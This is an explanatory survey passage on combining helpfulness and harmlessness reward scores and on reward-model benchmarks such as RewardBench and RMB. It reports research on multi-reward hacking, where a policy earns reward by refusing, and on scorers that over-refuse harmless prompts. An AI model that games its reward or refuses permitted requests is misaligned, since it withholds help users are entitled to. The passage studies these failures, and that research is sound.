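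The helpfulness score also includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. If a better explanation raised C's helpfulness from 0.10 to 0.50, its product would be 0.49, just above B's 0.48, and C would rank first. The developer therefore makes part of the trade-off when defining helpfulness, before combining the scores.

Multiplying the scores has a practical advantage over adding them, because changing the scale of one score doesn't change the ranking. If every harmlessness score is four times as large, every product is too. But the scores need a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score would put A first, with 1.98 against 1.68 for B.

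Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero and can be negative. A response that scored −2 on both goals would get a product of +4, so a developer who wants to multiply these scores has to transform them first.

### From Bradley-Terry scores to probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by choosing a reference response for each goal that counts as good enough. The gap between a candidate's score and the reference's gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the candidate. The method then adds the logarithms of these probabilities:

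$$R(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. If the scores in the example are probabilities of beating the reference, this rule gives the same ranking as the product column, and B's 0.48 is the estimated probability that B is good on both goals.

The next table shows what would happen if the developer added the raw gaps instead.

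| Response | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Sum of gaps | Probability of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 0.48 |
| C | −2.20 | 3.89 | 1.69 | 0.10 |

The refusal nearly ranks first by the sum of the raw gaps. Raising its harmlessness probability from 0.98 to 0.99 would increase its sum to 2.40 and put it first, but would hardly change its product. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out, a learned reward model probably can't reliably make such fine distinctions among responses that are already very good. The transformation keeps these distinctions from determining the ranking.

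Multiplying the two probabilities relies on two assumptions. The first is that, for a given prompt and response, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. That would fail if people who found a response harmful also tended to call it unhelpful. For example, if half the people judging a response rated it good on both goals and the other half rated it bad on both, the product would be 0.25, but the true probability of being good on both would be 0.5.

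The second assumption is that the developer has chosen sensible references, which affect the ranking much as weights do. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". If C were such a refusal, it would have an even chance of beating the reference, and the same shift would lower B's harmlessness probability from 0.80 to about 0.08. C would then outrank B by 0.050 to 0.045. For the combined goals, they used less demanding references. When picking the best of several samples, they used the starting model's median score on each goal.

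Researchers tested the rule of summing transformed scores with two small reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. For each prompt, they sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores.

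This is good evidence that the rule selects responses that do well on both goals. However, the definition of a win favours the rule, because a response that is extremely helpful but slightly below the median on harmlessness counts as a failure. The judge was also trained on the same data as the scorers, so it may make the same mistakes.

### When success on one goal earns a reward

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed weighted sum can hide the individual scores and steer training towards whichever objective is easiest, even when every score is meaningful.

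*FACES* (2026) compared four rules for combining five scores, using each rule to select the top 457 of 1,829 responses from emotional-support conversations. A response counted as a critical failure if its score for strategy or outcome was in the bottom quarter. The linear sum selected 11 critical failures, about 2% of its choices, and the other three rules selected none. Because the test defines failure by some of the same scores that the rules combine, it shows which rules can select a response despite a low score, but not whether the selected responses were better for the people who received them.

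*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines symmetric rules, which treat two rewards alike. Suppose 0.5 is the pass mark for both goals in the example. A passes only on helpfulness, C passes only on harmlessness, and B passes on both. Adding the passes puts B first and ties A with C. If a policy can learn to refuse much more easily than it can learn to help, this tie lets it earn reward easily by refusing. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of training, any symmetric rule that rewards success on one goal eventually favours the behaviour that earns the easier reward more reliably.

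This proof doesn't apply when the passes are multiplied, because a response that succeeds on only one goal scores zero. Li and colleagues instead propose choosing one score as an anchor and counting the other only when a response passes on the anchor. The ranking would be B, C, A with harmlessness as the anchor and B, A, C with helpfulness. Their experiments covered only mathematics and programming, with correctness as the anchor. The method might work less well for assistants, because a harmlessness score is much less reliable than an automatic check of an answer.

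### Llama 2's switch

Meta combined its two Llama 2 reward models by using only one of their scores for each response:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tags marked prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. In the example, C wins if the prompt is tagged, because only the safety scores count. If the prompt is untagged, A wins, because all three safety scores are above 0.15, so only helpfulness counts. B doesn't win in either case, although it is the only response that does reasonably well on both goals.

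The rule treats a safety score of 0.16 very differently from one of 0.14. If A's safety score fell from 0.20 to 0.14 on an untagged prompt, its final score would drop from 0.90 to 0.14, and B would rank first. A would still rank above C, the refusal, because the rule would compare A's safety score of 0.14 with C's helpfulness score of 0.10. A response below the safety threshold can therefore outrank one above it.

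On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. If the scorer did equally well on untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe responses to them would be scored on helpfulness alone. The tags therefore matter a great deal, because they make the safety score count even when it is above the threshold.

Before reinforcement learning, Meta reversed the sigmoid that had put the scores between 0 and 1, then standardised the results. This made training more stable and balanced the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither step changes which response ranks first among those scored together.

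### ArmoRM's gating network

A developer can let the weights vary smoothly with the prompt, which is a middle option between a fixed weight and a hard switch. ArmoRM does this with a gating network, a small neural network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each of the model's 19 objectives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses and very little for mathematics problems.

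The gate takes the language model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, passes it through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The language model already computes this hidden state when it scores a response, so the gate adds very little computation.

Most of the objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity, and a gate that can't use negative weights can't subtract the effect of length. The researchers therefore corrected each score $r_i$ before weighting it:

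$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) \, r'_i(x,y)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for objective *i*. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For example, if $\lambda$ for helpfulness were 0.3, a long response with a helpfulness of 0.80 and a verbosity of 0.90 would get a corrected helpfulness score of 0.53. A shorter one with 0.75 and 0.40 would get 0.63 and rank above it on helpfulness.

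The correction removes the relationship across the whole dataset, so it can be wrong for a particular prompt. For example, the careful answer about paracetamol is longer because it contains useful warnings, and it might lose points for them.

To train the gate, the researchers froze everything else and used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from ten preference datasets:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)]\big)$$

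The scaling factor β is necessary because the heads learned from grades between 0 and 1, which makes the gaps between responses small. A gap of 0.02 would give a predicted preference of only 50.5% without β, but gives 88% with β at 100. β started at that value and changed during training. Training the gate took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

To test whether the weights need to depend on the prompt, the researchers also learned a single set of weights for all prompts in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on RewardBench. Chat Hard contains the more difficult chat comparisons, and the prior sets count half as much as the other categories.

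| Weights | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Gating | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

Gating raised the overall score by about four points, of which roughly 3.2 came from Chat Hard and only 0.4 from safety. The safety gain is surprisingly small, given that dangerous prompts were a main reason for letting the weights vary, but fixed weights already did well on safety, so there was less to gain. The comparison also doesn't test whether learned weights beat weights set by hand, because both versions used learned weights.

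A later model for images and text gained less from its gate. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a gate to pick the three most relevant of 21 dimensions for each prompt and give the rest no weight. On VL-RewardBench, a model with one score got 64.6%. Labels for each of the 21 dimensions raised this to 69.8% without a gate, and adding the gate raised it to 70.8%, so most of the improvement came from the more detailed scores and labels.

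Dropping dimensions is risky for harmlessness. If the gate drops the harmful-content dimension because a prompt looks innocent, a dangerous response loses no points for being dangerous. The full model scored only 51.2% on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, close to random guessing, but 81.3% on the safety part of another benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the gate caused the low score.

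ArmoRM has a milder form of this problem. Its gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so ArmoRM still ranks all responses to a given prompt by the same weighted sum. If the gate gave the example's question weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A would win despite its harmlessness score of 0.20. A gate can choose better weights for a type of prompt, but it can't adjust them when a response is unexpectedly harmful.

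### The value judgement inside a learned weight

When a developer writes down weights of 0.8 and 0.2, other people can read them and object. A gate learns to set the weights from preference data. ArmoRM's gate learned from about a million preference pairs, including 340,000 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded the responses, and 157,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The weight it gives safety therefore depends partly on GPT-4's grades and on the choices Anthropic's crowdworkers made in 2022.

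Those workers judged only one goal on each type of prompt, so their choices give little evidence of how to weigh the goals on a question like the one about paracetamol, where both matter. Datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF label both goals on the same pair of responses, but someone still has to decide which response wins when the labels disagree.

The learned weights can also be hard to interpret. In the blog post by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, the largest weight for the request for synonyms of "beautiful" was 0.199, on code complexity. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the gate only to predict the preferred response, and several of the 19 objectives overlap, so very different weights may work equally well in training.

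*Pragma-VL* makes the judgement more explicit by giving GPT-4o a written guide with five pairs of weights to choose from. The last column applies each pair to the example.

| Type of request in the guide | Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely harmless | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Mostly harmless | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| Controversial, with a clear trade-off between responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | B |
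| Clearly risky, but not extremely dangerous | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| Explicitly dangerous, illegal or severely unethical | 0.0 | 1.0 | C |

A developer can dispute each line of this guide. For instance, A outscores B by only 0.69 to 0.66 on a mostly harmless request, and weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would reverse their order.

The reward model, however, learns from weights that differ slightly from those in the guide. GPT-4o labelled every response five times, and the method moves the weights by a random amount that tends to be larger when the labels for one goal vary much more than those for the other. If a request calls mainly for harmlessness but GPT-4o's harmlessness scores vary more than its helpfulness scores, the weights move towards 0.5 and 0.5. Harmlessness then counts for less on some of the requests where harm is hardest to judge. A developer might well want it to count for more on those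 requests, but would have to read the algorithm as well as the guide to notice the change.

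## How is each score tested, and how accurate is it?

Every rule for combining scores depends on the scores being accurate. If the harmlessness scorer rates a dangerous response above a safe one, even a well-chosen weight may only increase the effect of the mistake. Researchers therefore test reward models on responses they have already ranked.

### Accuracy on pairs and on longer lists

The usual measure is accuracy on labelled pairs. A tester gives the reward model a prompt with a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$, and counts the share of *N* pairs in which the better one gets the higher score:

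$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a scorer gets the same credit whether it puts the careful answer about paracetamol ahead of the full one by 0.01 or by 3.

Noisy labels limit measured accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum on older test sets, such as Anthropic's, at 60% to 70% because annotators often disagree. A reward model with 68% accuracy on such a set may therefore be close to the highest score the test allows. Newer benchmarks mostly use pairs of responses whose difference can be checked, such as a bug in one of two programs.

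In a harder version of the test, the reward model has to pick the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Suppose a reward model has a 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one. If its errors were independent, it would pick the correct response only 73% of the time. In practice the errors tend to occur together, because a correct response with an unusually low score may score below all three wrong ones.

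*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of different lengths, each with one winner and at least two losers. A list counts as correct only if the winner beats every loser. The same list is slightly harder for a language model that judges each pair separately than for a trained scorer, because the language model's judgments don't have to fit into one ranking. With two losers, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time for the language model and a third of the time for the trained scorer.

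### What the benchmarks count as helpful and harmless

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs of replies in four sections, plus several older test sets. Three sections concern helpfulness in a broad sense. Chat compares good and poor replies to open-ended requests, Chat Hard includes replies that look good but answer a slightly different question, and Reasoning compares correct mathematics and code with faulty versions.

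The Safety section has 740 pairs in five subsets:

- Refusals Dangerous and Refusals Offensive have 100 pairs each, and the refusal is always the better response.
- Do Not Answer has 136 pairs, again with the refusal as the better response.
- XSTest Should Refuse has 154 pairs with prompts that deserve a refusal.
- XSTest Should Respond has 250 pairs with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the better response answers them.

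Harmlessness here means refusing when a refusal is right and answering otherwise. No pair asks which of two safe answers gives the better warning.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them new messages from real users. Five of its six sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The last of these, Ties, tests whether a scorer treats equally good responses alike. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score well above "brown", and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green". The sixth section, Safety, has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply.

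Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate content from style. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, and the researchers made three versions of each: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. In the "hard" comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The Safety part has 284 harmful prompts, where the better response refuses, and 157 prompts that only sound harmful, where the better response answers.

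RMB is the only one of the four with a full set of tests for each goal, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Most of its prompts come from real conversations. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then graded responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale. RMB can therefore rank two harmless responses. Zhou and colleagues explain that a request about violent crime should get a firm refusal, while a response to a message about self-harm should also show care.

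This finer standard makes the labels less reliable. When three people checked samples of 200 pairs, they agreed with the harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time on RMB and 89.1% on RewardBench, where most of the choices are obvious. Agreement on helpfulness was about 75% on both.

### Comparing two vectors of scores

These tests assume one score per response, so a tester has to decide how to handle several. Liu and colleagues define a multi-objective model's accuracy by comparing the two responses' score vectors element by element. This method gives a clear verdict only when the same response scores higher on every element. It gives none in the running example, where the full answer scored higher for helpfulness (2.0 against 1.0) and the careful answer scored higher for harmlessness (1.0 against −0.5).

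Testing each score against labels for the quality it is supposed to measure is usually more informative than requiring the better response to win on every score. The second test would change what the accuracy means, because guessing would get 25% with two unrelated scores and about 3% with five. A model with a verbosity score would also fail that test whenever the better response was shorter.

Liu and colleagues tested the separate correctness and verbosity scores given by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an Nvidia model. A good correctness score should separate right responses from wrong ones at any length, and a good verbosity score should separate long responses from short ones whether or not they are right. Both scores did this only on the Safety prompts, where one response refuses and the other gives harmful information. On mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong responses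 overlapped heavily, so the score can miss most of the errors in a difficult subject.

### Testing a score on the wrong goal

A scorer can also look far worse than it is. Lambert and colleagues ran RewardBench on the two models from *Safe RLHF*, which its developers released under the name Beaver:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver helpfulness model | 81.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 34.6% |
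| Beaver cost model | 61.7% | 42.3% | 81.8% | 54.8% |

The helpfulness model had the lowest overall score in the full results, 45.4, which is below random guessing. Used alone, it rewards dangerous answers, as its 29.4% on Safety suggests. Its developers deliberately left harmlessness to the cost model, and their annotation method can count dangerous instructions as helpful. A helpfulness model that scores such instructions above a refusal has therefore learned its labels correctly. The cost model, which is meant to catch them, scored 81.8%.

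Lambert and colleagues recommend testing each part of such a system only on the benchmark sections it is responsible for. By that standard, the helpfulness model's Safety score does not count against it. Its low scores on Chat Hard and Reasoning are weaknesses, however, because the cost model is not responsible for those tasks.

Testers also have to reverse the sign of a cost model's output. Otherwise a good cost model would get a Safety accuracy far below 50%.

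### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Suppose a harmlessness scorer always rates a refusal above an answer. It has learned nothing about harm, but it would do well on most safety tests:

| Benchmark | Refusal is better | Answer is better | Accuracy of always preferring the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Safety | 490 | 250 | 66% |
| RM-Bench, Safety | 284 | 157 | 64% |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 450 | 0 | 100% |

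A policy trained with this scorer would learn to refuse the paracetamol question. The tester can find the problem only by including prompts that deserve an answer and reporting their results separately from those for prompts that should be refused. The scorer would get 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second, and the average would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Real reward models show milder versions of both faults. These are some of Lambert and colleagues' results:

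| Model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Do Not Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% | 90.4% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% | 37.5% |

ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B can mostly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat favours refusals, even for most of the harmless prompts, yet it still averaged 76.3% on the Safety section. UltraRM-13B favours answers, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to training that focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. The harmlessness specialists in Tanwar and Atanasova's study of 54 small models favoured refusals even more strongly than Qwen1.5-14B-Chat.

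RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench overall, but its Safety section can't detect excessive refusal, because declining is always correct there. A developer who replaced RewardBench with RewardBench 2 would lose the 250 pairs that test for excessive refusal.

Even a balanced set of prompts tests only the choice between answering and refusing. Both the full answer and the careful answer about paracetamol would pass a "should answer" test against the refusal, so the test would not show whether the scorer penalizes the missing warning about liver disease. RMB's graded responses come closer to testing this.

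### Which models score highest

Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models. Their list of the top models has a different leader in most sections of RewardBench 2:

| Section | Highest score | Model | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 87.2% | LMUnit, built on Qwen2.5 72B | Language model judge |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained scorer |
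| Mathematics | 89.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model judge |
| Safety | 96.9% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Trained scorer |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4% | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained scorer |
| Ties | 90.6 | LMUnit, built on Llama 3.1 70B | Language model judge |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best average, 84.1, with only 8 billion parameters. It returns a single score and got 96.7% on Safety, so a model can do well on that section without a separate harmlessness score. The general-purpose judges did somewhat worse on Safety, with 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4. Their strength was in subjects where the judge has to know or work out the right answer.

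The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer language models would probably score higher on mathematics and factual accuracy. Researchers still use the benchmark to evaluate newer methods. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses it to test written guidance for judges but leaves out Ties because the judges had to choose one best response.

The training data affects which sections a scorer does well on. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, preference data from the Skywork project helped most with safety and staying on topic, while data from Tulu, an open project for training chat models, helped more with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average score for every base model. On mathematics, the base model mattered much more than the data.

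RM-Bench shows how much style can distort these scores. In the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B led overall with 70.1% and led Safety with 95.7%. Its accuracy across all subjects was 89.0% when the better response had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the worse response did. Safety was by far the easiest subject for nearly every model. High Safety scores are less impressive than they look because a refusal differs so obviously from a set of harmful instructions that a model can tell them apart without detecting subtle errors.

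### Do models that are good at one goal do worse at the other?

On RMB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model on helpfulness, judging 83.8% of pairs correctly, and GPT-4o was the most accurate on harmlessness, at 81.4%. GPT-4 wrote the labels, which may have favoured GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues ranked the top ten models on each goal and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They concluded that a reward model can't easily be competitive on both goals.

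The published scores allow a closer look. This table ranks the ten models with the highest overall scores, separately for the lists and the pairs:

| Model | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 10 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
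| Mistral Large | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

These ranks are based on rounded scores and don't reproduce the −0.57 correlation exactly. The correlation is about −0.67 for the lists but 0.08 for the pairs, so the trade-off appears mainly in the lists, which are the harder test. Averaging each model's two scores before ranking gives a correlation of −0.19.

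Some of the drop in accuracy from pairs to lists may come from neutral verdicts. Zhou and colleagues report that language model judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies. One neutral verdict is enough to fail a whole list. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 76.4% on pairs to 51.8% on lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is outside the top ten, fell from 66.1% to 29.9%. Giving a neutral verdict on harmful material is a different problem from confusing helpfulness with harmlessness.

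Trained scorers don't have this problem, but Starling-RM-34B still ranks second on harmlessness and near the bottom on helpfulness in both tests, while Eurus-RM-7B shows the reverse. Eurus was trained for difficult reasoning tasks, so the difference may reflect what each developer chose to train for.

Looking only at the top ten also makes a trade-off more likely to appear. A model that is weak on one goal gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other, while models that are weak on both drop out. Across all 19 models in the published results, the correlation between the averaged rankings is about +0.67, so models that are better at one goal are usually better at the other too. The later Skywork-Reward-V2 results on RMB show the same pattern. RMB gives good evidence that some strong reward models perform unevenly across the two goals, but much weaker evidence that this is unavoidable.

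Accuracy on harmlessness also varied a lot by subject, even for the best models, which a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show. They did well on non-violent crime and on specialised advice, a category that would probably include the paracetamol question. On sexual content, some got over 70% while others did worse than guessing, and all were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

### Social bias behind a high score

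Askell and colleagues defined harmlessness to include avoiding discrimination, which tests of refusal hardly measure. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for discrimination and studied five closely, including ArmoRM. The five scored between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, so general weakness can't explain their failures.

One of the tests used StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with several possible continuations. If the context introduces a girl, for example, one continuation might fit a stereotype about girls, another might contradict it, and a third might be about something unrelated. The researchers measured how often each model scored the continuation that contradicts the stereotype above the one that fits it. An unbiased scorer should do so about half the time. These are the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2,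 converted from log-odds to percentages:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Higher score for contradicting the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure is almost perfectly neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. The religion result is based on few pairs and could be due to chance. The gender result is part of a wider pattern, as 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

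A second test of gender bias, Winogender, gave different results. It uses sentences about occupations that differ only in the pronoun. ArmoRM scored the female version higher 51% of the time, the most balanced result of the five models. On StereoSet, however, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, scoring the stereotypical continuation higher in about two thirds of pairs. A developer who ran only Winogender would have missed this bias.

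A scorer can also avoid stereotypes unhelpfully, by preferring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, while the other four models did so in 5% to 13%. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2's figure fell to about 13%.

RewardBench scores predicted some of these results but not others. Across 24 models, their rank correlation was 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, morality and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. It was −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes, which could be chance, and −0.09 with the size of the gender bias on Winogender. The link with racial stereotypes disappeared in comparisons of models within the same family, so it may reflect differences between families such as Llama 3 and older models.

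Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies with these scorers, and their test sentences are unlike an assistant's usual replies, so the size of the effect on a real assistant is unknown. The cancelling biases are still a good reason to report harmlessness by category.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

There is strong evidence that a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it does in best-of-n selection, at least for helpfulness. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, all written by the same 8-billion-parameter model. They scored the chosen responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with these results, and the benchmark's Factuality section was the best single predictor.

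None of the seven tests measures harmlessness. The 0.87 supports using RewardBench 2 to choose a helpfulness scorer for best-of-n, but we can't tell from it whether a higher Safety score leads to safer choices.

Benchmark scores were much less closely related to policy performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about as well as the version trained on preference pairs.

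The match between reward model and policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of the base model, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty on the policy for drifting from its starting model. They advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the leading model itself.

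One reason for the difference between the two uses is that in best-of-n, the policy stays fixed and the reward model only has to order its responses, which is almost exactly what the benchmark tests. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes and may start to write responses unlike any in the benchmark. The size of the score gaps also matters. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the variance of a reward model's scores affects training, as does its accuracy. A scorer that rates three responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 may order them perfectly, but it provides only a weak signal for training the policy to favor one over another.

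Other studies also found that RewardBench scores predicted training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them. One possible cause is that developers had begun to tune their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues raise this possibility because scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

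There is little direct evidence on harmlessness scores. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of PPO on mathematics, code and safety, measuring safety with tests of toxic text and refusal. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it came from only four reward models and could be chance (p = 0.07). They also used "hard" accuracy for mathematics and safety but "normal" accuracy for code, which may have raised the correlation.

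Zhou and colleagues tested harmlessness with best-of-n, using reward models to choose among five responses to harmful requests from AdvBench. Rankings of the reward models on RMB matched these results better than rankings on RewardBench did, and RMB's lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. But AdvBench contains only requests that should be refused, so a reward model that always scores refusals highest would also do well on it.

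## How do the scores steer the training of a language model?

A reinforcement learning algorithm computes an advantage for each response, which is how much higher its reward was than expected for that prompt. It then updates the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each response gets only one advantage, so developers with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness must combine them before the update.

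### Fixed weights

The simplest method is to train the model on a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights. The total can then rise while one score falls, even if the response with the highest total does well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of the three answers to the paracetamol question. With the scores from the running example, the totals are 1.5 for the full answer, 2.0 for the careful answer and 0.0 for the refusal. In an idealised training step, the algorithm multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where *s* is the total and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This table follows the policy as the steps accumulate:

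| Sum of step sizes | Full answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 47% | 17% | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 1.12 | 0.82 |

Harmlessness falls at first because the policy stops refusing long before it stops giving the full answer. Harmlessness recovers once the careful answer becomes the most common response. If a developer stopped training early, the policy would be less harmless than when training began.

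Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove a rule that predicts the direction of each small step:

$$\text{change in average } r_m \approx \eta \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

Here $r_m$ is the score for one objective, and the covariance is positive if responses with a high total also tend to have a high $r_m$. In the example, the covariance between harmlessness and the total is the variance of harmlessness (0.72) plus its covariance with helpfulness (−1.08). The sum is −0.36, so harmlessness falls. The covariance depends on which responses the policy currently writes, so its sign can change during training, as it does in this example.

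The same study tested nine methods of combining objectives, from fixed weights to methods that adjust the gradients, and one of its own. The main experiments trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. The base model mattered more than the method. Two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of those 19 runs, while Qwen3-1.7B usually improved on all three objectives. One of the Qwen2.5 models ended at 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights, so competition between the objectives caused much of the loss.

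However, the covariance rule didn't predict these losses. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was rarely negative. The rule describes one small step, and the combined effect of many steps with noisy samples can differ from what the rule predicts.

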